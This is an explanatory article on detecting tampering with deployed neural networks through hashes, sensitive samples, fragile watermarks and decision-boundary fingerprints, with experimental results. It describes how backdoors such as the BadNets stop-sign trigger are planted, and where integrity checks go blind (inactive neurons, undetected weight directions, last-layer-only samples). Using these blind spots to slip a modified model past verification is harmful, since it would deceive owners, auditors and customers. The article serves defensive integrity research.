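# Sensitive samples and fragile watermarks for checking that a neural network has not been changed

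## What does it mean to check that a deployed network is the approved one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large collection of numbers set during training. Anyone who can change the weights can change the network's behaviour, often without a visible trace. Sensitive samples and fragile watermarks are two families of techniques that aim to detect even small changes by comparing a deployed network with a reference model, the version that somebody trained, tested or certified. Researchers began developing them for image classifiers in 2018, and some have since tried to adapt the idea to language models that companies serve over the internet.

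### From weights to answers

A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ by its weights $w_i$, adds offsets $b_i$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$, giving $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The possible answers are classes such as "stop sign" in an image classifier, and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model. A language model generates text by picking a token, appending it to the text so far and running the whole computation again.

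A formula known as softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three answers have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and as the temperature falls towards zero the first answer's probability approaches 1. Language models usually draw the next token at random from these probabilities, so the temperature affects how much the text varies from one run to the next. The log probability of an answer is the logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.41 for the first answer at temperature 1. Some services return log probabilities along with the text.

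The margin on an input is the gap between the top two scores, which is 1 in the example. Inputs with a margin of zero, where two classes tie, make up the decision boundary. A small change to the weights moves all the logits a little, which may change the label if the margin is narrow but not if it is wide. Much of the work on these checks therefore involves finding inputs with a narrow margin.

### Who checks whom

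In the original case, an owner trains a classifier and uploads it to a cloud host, which runs it and answers queries. According to *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), an attacker may alter the model on its way to the cloud or in storage there, and the host itself may swap in a compressed version to save memory and computing time. The owner keeps a copy of the original and can compute the right output for any input, but can only send inputs to the deployed model and read its outputs.

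A customer of an API, the interface through which a program sends queries to a hosted model, often has less information to work with. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a host that advertises and bills for one model while serving another. The host may do this to save money, or to manage load by sending requests to a different variant when one is busy. A host can also substitute on only a fraction of requests, which, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, saves money while leaving most responses unchanged. If the advertised model's weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy. If they are secret, the customer can only compare current answers with ones recorded earlier.

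In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) work from that last position and cite incidents from 2025. Altered system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text) reached Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, three times that year. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded the responses of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Both faults affected customers even though neither was in the weights.

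An auditor, or the laboratory itself, may also want to check that the version in service is the one it approved. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give the example of an auditor who examines a model before release and must later decide whether the released model is the same one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that an evaluation of one version needs fresh review when the developer deploys an update. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the task of matching the safety-evaluated version to the one in production to a company's own auditors, who can at least ask to see the files. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models through APIs and found none that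 lets an external party confirm that the served model is the evaluated one. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, but an outsider cannot tie those results to the served model.

A party's access to a model determines which checks it can run. White-box access means seeing the weights, grey-box access means seeing outputs with their probabilities, and black-box access means seeing only the returned label or text. A party can have different access to the two models it is comparing. The owner in the cloud example has white-box access to the reference model and black-box access to the deployed one. The host decides whether to offer grey-box access. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, Together.ai returned them for a single token, and Anthropic did not return any.

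### What can change

Tampering, as this literature needs the word, covers any change to the deployed model that the checking party has not approved. A well-meant update counts as much as sabotage does. These are the changes that experiments most often use:

- Full fine-tuning continues the training on new data and can shift every weight.
- A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and adds to some of them a correction built from two small trained matrices.
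- A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in the weights that yields an attacker's chosen output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input.
- Pruning deletes weights, or sets them to zero, to make the model smaller.
- Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 16.
- Replacement puts a different model, typically a cheaper one, behind the same name.

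Some of these changes are barely noticeable in use. In one case that He and colleagues mention, compression shrank an image classifier 49-fold and lowered its accuracy by 0.33%.

A hosted service contains system prompts, safety filters, sampling settings and serving software as well as weights. The result of a check that queries the service depends on all of these, whereas a check of the weight file depends only on the weights. A query check also doesn't distinguish malicious changes from benign ones, as He and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The owner has to prepare new test inputs after each approved update.

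### The hash, and the missing file

Anyone who can read the network's file can check it with a long-established tool, the cryptographic hash function. It computes a short string, called the digest, from a file of any length. For the common function SHA-256, the digest is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same digest, changing even one bit gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The checking party therefore records the digest at approval and recomputes it later. If the two digests match, the bytes are the same.

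Engineers already do this with models. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that stores a SHA-256 digest beside a saved model and checks the digest before loading the model. A model is usually a directory of files, so *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) identifies the exact version by a list of the files' hashes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes storage in which each component's address is its hash, so a modified component has a different address.

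A remote user has no file to hash but can ask the host for a digest. He and colleagues point out that a dishonest host can report the digest of the original model, or even return the original file, while serving something else. In the survey by Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Replicate comes closest to offering a remote hash. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available under their old hashes. This protects against mistakes and undeclared updates, but it is weaker against a host that lies, because the customer still has to trust that the answers come from the hashed files. Trusted hardware is meant to address this problem.

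Other identifiers offer less assurance. OpenAI's older API returns a field named system_fingerprint, which its documentation says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of this field for six model names over two months in 2026, keeping the prompt, random seed and temperature fixed. The most stable of the six, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that customers treat as frozen, returned 37 different values, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of requests. A user who took each new value to mean that the model had changed would report changes constantly.

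### Why a test score is not enough

A tampered network can pass a standard accuracy test, so a checker who has neither the model's file nor a trustworthy identifier cannot rely on that test alone. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained one traffic-sign detector on a set of US road images and another on the same set plus altered copies, in which they added a small yellow square to a stop sign and changed its label to "speed limit". On unaltered images, the clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy and the backdoored one 89.3%. With the square added, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A version that used a picture of a flower as its trigger scored 90.2% on unaltered images, slightly better than the clean network. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit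 sign with 95% confidence.

The averages hide a drop in the yellow-square network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. An examiner who had the honest network's score for each class might have grown suspicious. But a backdoor need not cause such a drop. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, with 90 different backdoors, the error on clean images was never more than 0.17% above that of the honest network.

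Accuracy tests can miss quantization even when nobody is trying to hide it. Cai and colleagues ran several language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after 8-bit quantization. Llama-3-70B went from 78.17% to 77.84%, and Gemma-2-9B went from 71.86% to 71.89%. Individual answers change much more than these totals suggest. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 68.9% to 68.7% under 4-bit quantization, although 4.84% of its predictions flipped between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) gives an extreme case in which a model from the company Cohere scored 69.522% on a set of school mathematics problems both before and after 8-bit quantization, although 12.4% of its answers flipped, with equal numbers going each way.

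Comparing the deployed model's answers with the reference model's would expose changes like these, provided that the unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same input. The comparison helps much less against a backdoor or a narrowly targeted change, because the two models then agree on nearly every ordinary input. When He and colleagues tested a sign classifier that an attacker had retrained to misread stop signs, two ordinary images revealed the change in only 10.6% of trials.

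### A query that shifts and a mark that breaks

*VerIDeep* addresses this by choosing the queries. The owner uses the reference model to adjust ordinary images slightly, so that the network's output on them responds as strongly as possible to changes in the weights. Each adjusted image is called a sensitive sample, and a set of them stored with the reference model's outputs is called a fragile fingerprint. Two sensitive samples were enough to detect the retrained sign classifier in 100% of trials. Making a fingerprint does not change the model, and because the adjusted images still look ordinary, the host should have trouble telling a check from normal traffic.

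A fragile watermark, unlike sensitive samples, requires the owner to alter the model first. The owner hides a mark in the weights, or trains a particular response into the network, so that later modification destroys it. Reading a mark in the weights takes white-box access, which is also what a hash needs, so such a mark is only worth using if it offers something more, such as showing where the model was changed. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) uses "fragile watermark" for both methods, but separate names are more useful here because only one of them changes the model. Both differ in purpose from the older robust watermarks, which owners use to prove that a stolen model is theirs and which must survive the edits that a fragile watermark has to detect.

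Three rates describe how well any such check performs. Suppose a researcher makes 100 altered copies of a model and the check flags 97 of them. The detection rate is 97%, and the missing rate, the share of altered models that pass, is 3%. If the researcher also runs the check 1,000 times on the unaltered model and it reports a change 4 times, the false alarm rate is 0.4%. Gao and colleagues treat the detection rate as the most important measure, but it depends heavily on which alterations were tested. A check that catches every heavily fine-tuned copy may still miss a backdoor confined to a few weights.

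False alarms matter most to someone who checks often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an hourly check on a model that never changes would raise about 35 false alarms a year. He and colleagues could put their rate at zero because their classifiers always return the same output for the same input. Language models behind APIs are not guaranteed to do this. Honest hosts choose their own temperatures, token cutoffs and default system prompts, and *API-TAIL* notes that they usually leave those choices undocumented.

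## How is a sensitive sample computed?

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) presented the method again, with revised experiments, a year after the *VerIDeep* preprint. The owner has to choose the images without knowing how an attacker will change the weights, and so needs a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on the particular change.

### From a weight change to a gradient

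Write $f(W,x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, where $W$ is the list of weights that the owner wants to watch. The output consists of $r$ numbers $f_1,\dots,f_r$, one for each class. If an attacker adds $\Delta w$ to the weights, the squared size of the shift in the output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\bigl(f_i(W+\Delta w,x)-f_i(W,x)\bigr)^2$$

The owner would like the $x$ that makes this sum largest, but can't compute it without knowing $\Delta w$. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives a workable approximation:

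$$f_i(W+\Delta w,x)\approx f_i(W,x)+\nabla_W f_i(W,x)\cdot\Delta w$$

The gradient $\nabla_W f_i$ has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which $f_i$ changes as that weight increases. The dot product multiplies each entry by the change in that weight and adds the results. The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the size of $\Delta w$, so the approximation works well for small changes to the weights and may be poor for large ones.

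The shift in output $i$ is thus roughly "gradient times change". He and colleagues then treat the squared shift as proportional to the squared length of the gradient alone, and add up over the outputs:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\bigl\|\nabla_W f_i(W,x)\bigr\|^2=\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2$$

They call $S$ the sensitivity. The expression on the right puts all the gradients in one matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Its Frobenius norm, marked by the $F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacker's $\Delta w$ no longer appears, so the owner can compute $S$ for any image from the reference model alone.

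### What the gradient norm leaves out

The step from "gradient times change" to "gradient norm" does not hold for every change. The dot product of two vectors also depends on the angle $\theta$ between them. With $g$ for the gradient of a single output,

$$(g\cdot\Delta w)^2=\|g\|^2\,\|\Delta w\|^2\cos^2\theta$$

If the change points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely, then the average of $\cos^2\theta$ is $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of weights. The mean squared shift is therefore

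$$\frac{\|\Delta w\|^2\,\|g\|^2}{s}$$

Summing $\|g\|^2$ over the outputs gives $S$. Maximizing $S$ is therefore optimal, to first order, against random changes of a fixed size, but it may not be optimal against a particular attack.

A change to the weights can leave the output the same even on an input with a large gradient norm. Suppose a linear model has output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with weights $(1,-1)$, and an attacker adds $(0.01, 0.01)$ to the weights. On the input $(1,1)$, the output moves from 0 to 0.02. On $(10,-10)$, it stays at 20 because the gain of 0.1 from the first weight cancels the loss of 0.1 from the second. The gradient of this model with respect to its weights is the input itself, so the gradient norm is ten times as large on $(10,-10)$ as on $(1,1)$. An owner who ranked inputs by gradient norm would therefore choose $(10,-10)$ and fail to detect this change. For random changes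 of the same size, the ranking would be right, since the typical (root mean square) shift is about 0.14 on $(10,-10)$ and 0.014 on $(1,1)$.

A second input whose gradient points in a different direction can detect the change that the first one misses. On $(10,10)$ the same attack moves the output by 0.2, and any change to the two weights alters the output on at least one of $(10,-10)$ and $(10,10)$. A short fingerprint can't cover every change to a real network, because the network has far more weights than the fingerprint has outputs. A set of $n$ samples supplies at most $n\times r$ gradients. When the network has more weights than that, some directions of change are perpendicular to all the gradients, and a small change along such a direction leaves every output the same to first order. Attackers choose changes that produce a particular behaviour rather than changing weights at random,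 and only experiments on actual attacks can show whether those changes tend to lie along the undetected directions.

### Climbing towards a sensitive image

The owner starts from an ordinary image $v_0$ and looks for a nearby image with a high $S$:

$$\max_x\; S(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_j\le 255\ \text{for every pixel } j,\qquad \|x-v_0\|\le\varepsilon$$

The pixel limits keep the image valid. The cap $\varepsilon$ keeps it looking ordinary. He and colleagues search by projected gradient ascent:

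1. Compute how $S$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises $S$.
3. Set any pixel that has fallen below 0 to 0, and any that has risen above 255 to 255. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the image reaches the distortion cap or the search has taken 1,000 steps.

Step 1 requires second derivatives, because $S$ consists of gradients with respect to the weights and must itself be differentiated with respect to the pixels. Standard software computes these automatically. Each image took an average of 3.2 seconds on one 2017-era graphics card. The search finds a nearby maximum, which may not be the highest, and different starting photographs lead to different sensitive samples.

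When He and colleagues removed the cap and ran the search for tens of thousands of steps, sensitivity rose steeply and then levelled off, while visible artefacts built up in the image. In the preprint, they measure distortion relative to the intensity of the original image, which they found worked better than the plain difference. They also tried altering photographs more crudely, by adding random noise, rotating them or warping them. On a backdoored face recogniser, all three methods exposed the change to the model more often than untouched photographs did, but less often than sensitive samples, and their alterations were easier to see than those in sensitive samples.

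The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, in which an attacker slightly alters an input so that an unchanged network gives it a wrong label. The reference model can give a sensitive sample any label, as long as that label depends strongly on the weights.

It may seem odd that a formula about small shifts in the output should help a checker who sees only labels. Part of the explanation lies in softmax, which the preprint includes in the definition of the output. He and colleagues compute $S$ from the weights of the last layer only, and for a network with two classes it then reduces to

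$$S=4\,p_1^2\,p_2^2\,\|a\|^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities and $a$ is the list of numbers that enter the last layer. The factor $4p_1^2p_2^2$ is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but about 0.0004, more than 600 times smaller, when they are 0.99 and 0.01. With more classes the formula is longer, but the factor still falls to zero as one probability approaches 1. The factor therefore favours moving an image away from confident answers and towards inputs with a narrow margin, where a small shift can flip the label. Later researchers searched for such inputs directly.

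The other factor, $\|a\|^2$, increases with signal strength. In a single-layer network, $a$ is the image itself, as in the linear example, so brighter pixels raise $S$ directly. This is consistent with the samples He and colleagues built for a single-layer face recogniser, which were brighter than the original images and had many pixels at the limit of 255.

### Neurons that mask a change

Even a very sensitive image leaves part of the network untested. Many image classifiers use the nonlinear function ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron (one unit of a layer) is inactive on an image if its output there is zero. The next layer multiplies that zero by a weight, so an attacker can change the weights leading out of an inactive neuron by any amount without affecting the network's output on that image. The gradient for each of these weights is zero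 because it contains the neuron's output as a factor. The weights leading into the neuron also have a gradient of zero, but a large enough change to them could switch the neuron on.

Raising $S$ doesn't solve this, since a large total can come from a few neurons. He and colleagues instead choose a given number of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible, a procedure they call Maximum Active-Neuron Cover. The owner generates a pool of sensitive samples, 500 in the 2019 experiments, and records which neurons each one activates. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, so they use a greedy method. They take the sample that activates the most neurons, then keep adding whichever sample activates the most neurons that no earlier choice has activated.

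In an example from the preprint, ten samples chosen this way for the face-recognition network VGG-Face activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. The other 800 were inactive on all ten images, so an edit to only their outgoing weights would have passed the check. Activating every neuron would not guarantee detection either. In the linear example, both weights have a large gradient on $(10,-10)$, but the change still cancels out.

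### The 2019 experiments

He and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of tampering with image networks that were small even then:

- **Backdoor.** The attacker retrained selected neurons of VGG-Face, a 16-layer network, so that it misidentified anyone who appeared with a trigger, which worked every time.
- **Stop sign to any other sign.** The attacker retrained a seven-layer classifier of German traffic signs on mislabelled images until it misread 98.6% of stop signs.
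- **Stop sign to a 100 km/h limit.** The attacker retrained the same classifier towards one specific wrong answer, with a success rate of 87.3%.
- **Compression.** The host stored a seven-layer classifier of small photographs in a quarter of the space and retrained it to recover its accuracy, which ended at 86.94%, against 87.59% for the original.

The check saw only the top label for each sample. It counted as a detection if at least one label differed from the reference model's. The missing rates, in per cent, fell quickly as the number of samples grew:

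| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign to any other sign | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign to 100 km/h limit | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compression | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

Compression was by far the hardest change to detect, and a single sample missed it about half the time. Adding a second sample reduced the miss rate more than it would have if samples failed independently. A single sample missed the first stop-sign attack in 12.26% of trials, so two independent samples would both miss it in about 1.5%. The actual figure was 0.04%, which suggests that the neuron cover picks samples that detect changes the others miss.

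Ordinary photographs can expose the same changes, but many more are needed. To reduce the missing rate for the 100 km/h attack to one in 100 million, the owner needed 309 ordinary images, 11 sensitive samples picked at random, or 3 picked by neuron cover. The 103-fold reduction from 309 images to 3 was the largest. At the same missing rate, the reduction was 83-fold for the other stop-sign attack, 18.5-fold for the backdoor and 16-fold for compression, which took 31 samples. Most of the 103-fold reduction comes from the sensitivity search, and neuron cover contributes a further factor of between three and four.

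These rates are averages over sets of samples, not over attacks. He and colleagues list one attacked model for each kind of tampering, and they repeated each test 10,000 times with newly drawn samples. A missing rate of 0.01% therefore means that about one set of samples in 10,000 failed to detect the tampering in that model. It is very weak evidence of how many attackers in 10,000 would escape detection, because another attacker might use a different trigger, use different training data or change the model less.

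The one-in-100-million figures need even more care. He and colleagues obtained them from 100 million repetitions. At 3.2 seconds per image, generating 500 new sensitive samples for every repetition would have taken one graphics card about 5,000 years, so the repetitions must have drawn on existing images. With ordinary images, each tenfold cut in the missing rate for the 100 km/h attack takes about 39 more images, as if each image had an independent 6% chance of exposing the change. The figures are good evidence that sensitive samples are far more efficient than ordinary ones against these models, but they are much too precise as estimates of the risk that a future attack goes unnoticed.

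### Returning more than a label

The owner can detect changes more easily if the host returns probabilities, because these can shift even when the label stays the same. For the backdoored face recogniser, He and colleagues found that one sample missed the change 5.93% of the time when the service returned only the top label. Adding the top label's probability, to two decimal places, cut the miss rate to 0.43%. When the service returned the probabilities of all classes, the miss rate was 0.21% at one decimal place and 0.00% at two.

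Rounding can remove much of this benefit, as the preprint's results for the other attacks show. On the compressed classifier, He and colleagues detected the change with two samples in 84.68% of trials when they compared top labels, but in only 69.92% when the output was the top label's probability to two decimals. They explain that most of these probabilities rounded to 100% both before and after compression. The lower figure presumably comes from comparing probabilities alone, since comparing the labels as well could not have done worse than comparing only the labels. On the traffic-sign classifier, most probabilities rounded to zero, and one sample detected the first stop-sign attack about as often with probabilities (88.76%) as with labels (87.68%).

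A list of the three most likely labels worked better than any rounded probability, and one sample was then enough to detect all four changes in every trial. This is probably because the candidates for second and third place often have nearly equal probabilities too, so a small change to the network has several chances to alter the order. An owner who can choose what the service returns would benefit from asking for such a list or for probabilities with many decimals, although the extra decimals also reveal harmless numerical differences between machines.

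### Changes outside the last layer

He and colleagues built their samples from the last layer's weights alone because they believed that all existing attacks had to modify that layer, and because they found the output most sensitive to it. An attack on earlier layers still changes the last layer's inputs, so a sample near a tie may well reveal it. But the search did not optimize for this, and the assumption about attackers is weaker today. A low-rank adapter, for instance, can leave the last layer's weights unchanged.

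In the preprint, He and colleagues tested arbitrary changes to a single-layer network that recognised 40 people's faces. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a randomly chosen share of its weights, from 0.1% to 80%. The detection rate rose with the share and was already above 95% when 1% of the weights were changed.

This setting is about as favourable to the method as possible. The gradient norm is the right measure for random noise, because such noise has no preferred direction. A single-layer network has no hidden neurons that could be inactive, and its last layer is the whole model. Noise of that size is also large compared with the weights of most trained networks, which are typically well below 1. He and colleagues had a sensible reason for choosing one layer, which was to make every weight matter about equally, and they argue that real attacks change a larger share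 of the weights. But the result doesn't show that samples built from the last layer would catch a small, deliberate edit deep inside a large network.

### Other ways to search

Several groups kept the idea of sensitivity but replaced the search method. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) argue that a sample only needs to be good enough, not the best possible. They set a threshold in advance, a shift of one percentage point in the returned probability, to allow for the tiny differences that honest hosting can cause. They then use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of equations, inequalities and logical conditions. Unlike gradient ascent, this method doesn't depend on a starting image or need the set of permitted images to have a convenient shape.

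Ideally the solver would find an image that exposes every possible tampered network, but that problem is too expensive to solve. Docena and colleagues instead describe a typical backdoor. They assume that the attacker raises 30% of the weights leading into the output, each by between 0.05 and 0.25, and lowers the others or leaves them alone. If $\delta$ stands for these changes and $a$ for the numbers entering the last layer, the solver must find an image with

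$$\delta\cdot a\ge 1$$

The condition requires the assumed attack to raise the output's logit by at least 1. On the starting photograph, such a rise would take the probability of "stop sign" from about 0.8% to 2.1%, enough to cross the threshold. The condition restores the dot product that the gradient norm discards, so the resulting sample responds to the direction in which the owner expects the weights to move. But the owner has to guess the attack, and a different kind of tampering would need a new description.

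The test network was tiny, with 60 hidden neurons in three layers, and distinguished stop signs from speed limit signs in grey images of 14 by 14 pixels. The solver found a sample in 71 seconds, and the backdoored network's output on it differed from the original's by 7.44 percentage points. A shift of that size may not change the label, so this check depends on the host returning probabilities.

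The main obstacle is scale, because each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive and the solver may have to consider every combination. Sixty neurons have about a billion billion combinations. Docena and colleagues shortened the search by recording how each neuron behaved on the training images. The solver first sets every neuron to its usual state. If it finds no solution, it removes these restrictions one at a time, starting with the least predictable neuron. The solver found samples for five of six network sizes with this shortcut, and for two without it. It ran out of computing resources on the sixth network, which had 180 hidden neurons, far fewer than the 4,096 in one layer of VGG-Face.

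Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, address a different difficulty, the huge number of possible images. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild them from those lists. They then search over the lists using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the candidates tried so far and uses it to choose the next. This method suits problems that have many local peaks and in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The same group continued this approach in *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

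Bai, He and colleagues (2024) tested the original gradient method more broadly in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*. They made ten separately attacked models for each kind of tampering and ran 100 checks on each, so their averages cover some variation between attacks. The gradient method did well against backdoors that rewrote much of the last layer. With one sample per check, it beat inputs placed between two classes by 3.7 percentage points on small photographs and by 2.1 on traffic signs. It did much worse against attacks that changed the model's answers on individual images while disturbing little else, and even five samples sometimes failed to detect them. One would expect this pattern from samples built on last-layer weights. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the neuron cover, because Bai and colleagues selected samples in complementary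 groups of ten but then pooled 1,000 of them and drew from the pool at random.

They also measured that computing one sensitive sample took 1.3 seconds for a network with 270,000 weights and 193 seconds for a vision model with 306.5 million. The time also depends on image size and the number of classes, because larger images have more pixels to adjust and the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every class. Two versions of ResNet50, a common image classifier, have nearly the same number of weights, but a sample took 3.7 seconds for the version that sorts small images into 10 classes and 141 seconds for the one that sorts larger images into 1,000. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *SDBF* that methods that place inputs near a decision boundary now detect tampering clearly better than methods that rely on gradient-defined sensitivity. Their own method combines the two.

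## Why do inputs near a decision boundary detect changes when only the label is returned?

When a host returns only labels, the owner cannot see most of the shift in a sensitive sample's scores, because the label stays the same until one class's score overtakes another's. The owner therefore needs to know how small a change to the weights could reorder the top classes.

### The smallest change that flips a label

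Let $m(W,x)$ be the margin between the top two classes on input $x$. After tampering adds $\Delta w$ to the weights, the new gap between those two classes is, to first order,

$$m(W+\Delta w,x)\approx m(W,x)+\nabla_W m(W,x)\cdot\Delta w$$

The label flips when this falls below zero. The dot product can't be lower than $-\|\nabla_W m\|\,\|\Delta w\|$, so the smallest change that can produce a tie has size

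$$d(x)=\frac{m(W,x)}{\|\nabla_W m(W,x)\|}$$

A change of that size flips the label only if it points directly against the gradient. With more than two classes, any other class might be the first to outscore the predicted one, so the relevant $d$ is the smallest over all the other classes.

In the linear example, suppose the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is the gap between two classes, with label A if positive and B if negative. With weights $(1,-1)$, the input $(1, 1.005)$ gives −0.005, so the label is B with a margin of 0.005. The gradient norm is 1.42 and $d$ is about 0.0035. The attacker's change of $(0.01, 0.01)$, of size 0.014, moves the output to 0.015 and flips the label to A. The input $(10,-10)$ has a gradient norm ten times as large, but its margin is 20, so only a change of size 1.41 or more, about 400 times the first input's $d$, can flip its label.

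For the last layer's weights, the ratio has a simple form. If $a$ is the list of numbers entering that layer, the margin's gradient is $a$ for the top class's weights and $-a$ for the rival's, which gives

$$d=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|a\|}$$

An owner can lower $d$ by narrowing the margin or by finding an image that produces larger inputs to the last layer. The simplest boundary methods only narrow the margin.

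### Half of all changes push the wrong way

A random change to the weights is as likely to widen a margin as to narrow it. In the linear example, a change of the attacker's size flips the label of $(1, 1.005)$ in 42% of directions. This share rises toward 50%, its upper limit, as the margin shrinks to zero. In a network with a million weights, the component of a random change along the gradient is typically only a thousandth of the change's size, so $d$ must be well below this component before the chance of a flip approaches 50%.

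The owner can get past 50% by using two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. Whichever way the boundary moves, it will cross one of them if it moves far enough. Another option is to use an input on which more classes tie. Suppose $K$ classes tie exactly and the tampering shifts their scores symmetrically. Each class is then equally likely to come out on top, and the reference label survives with probability $1/K$. The detection rate for one query is

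$$1-\frac1K$$

This gives 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Real searches don't reach exact ties, and real attacks aren't symmetrical, but this simple count explains much of what the experiments found.

### Edge-points

Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *AID*, use test inputs that they call edge-points. As Bai and colleagues describe the method in their 2024 paper, it adjusts an input to make the logits of all $C$ classes as equal as possible, by minimizing their variance:

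$$\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}(z_i-\bar z)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average logit. The method also searches for inputs that activate many neurons. This search requires white-box access to the reference model, but the check uses only the top label. Four or fewer edge-points detected eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoned training data and compression, with no false alarms.

Making every class tie gets harder as the number of classes grows. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar search for 1,000 steps, then measured how unequal the logits still were by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio was 0.07 for a network with 10 classes, 4.46 for one with 43 and 41.95 for one with 102. Running through all the neurons is also slow. On a 152-layer network, 1,000 steps for 150 samples took 430 seconds with the edge-point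 objective and 183 seconds with one that only approached the boundary.

### Queries from a generative model

Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, designed a check that customers and resellers could run as well as owners. A reseller may be able to query the approved model without being able to read its weights, so their search doesn't use the model's gradients. Like Kuttichira and colleagues, they search over an autoencoder's codes rather than over pixels, having trained it on images similar to the classifier's training data. An image's code is $z$, and the decoder $D$ turns codes back into images. The procedure then has four steps:

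1. Encode an ordinary image as $z$.
2. Find the smallest change $\Delta z$ for which the classifier gives $D(z+\Delta z)$ a different label from $D(z)$.
3. Draw random changes close to that one and decode them, which gives images just inside or just outside the boundary.
4. Compare each image with about ten reference images of its predicted class. Discard it if it differs from any of them by more than they differ from one another on average, and choose at random from the rest.

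Step 2 tries batches of random changes and moves towards those that narrow the gap between the top two classes, usually for fewer than 100 rounds. The search as written needs grey-box access to the approved model because the gap in the formula is between log probabilities, although Wang and colleagues call this black-box access. The later check needs only labels.

With the default settings, one query detected tampering in 59.0% of tests, two in 94.9% and five in all of them. If samples failed independently, two would have detected it in only 83%, so the samples probably complement each other, perhaps because some lie inside the boundary and others outside. Detection was much worse when the samples were further from the boundary. When Wang and colleagues scattered them further by using ten times as much noise in step 3, the two-query rate fell to 53.4%, and it took nine queries to detect tampering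 in every test. Detection was better with more classes. One query detected pruning in 57% of tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and in more than 90% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Wang and colleagues also report that two queries detected compression on CIFAR-10 in 98% of tests, compared with about 84.4% for sensitive samples. The 84.4% figure is the same as the one He and colleagues published in 2019 for a smaller network compressed in a different way. If Wang and colleagues took it from that paper, the gap may partly reflect the different networks.

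It is also unclear how natural the queries look. About 25% of the PublicCheck candidates passed the filter in step 4, compared with 1% of sensitive samples. But when Bai and colleagues generated PublicCheck samples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found the alterations much easier to see than those of pixel-based methods, with a wolf's eye visibly distorted in one image. The quality presumably depends on how well the autoencoder handles the type of image, and Wang and colleagues worked mostly on simpler collections, such as faces and digits.

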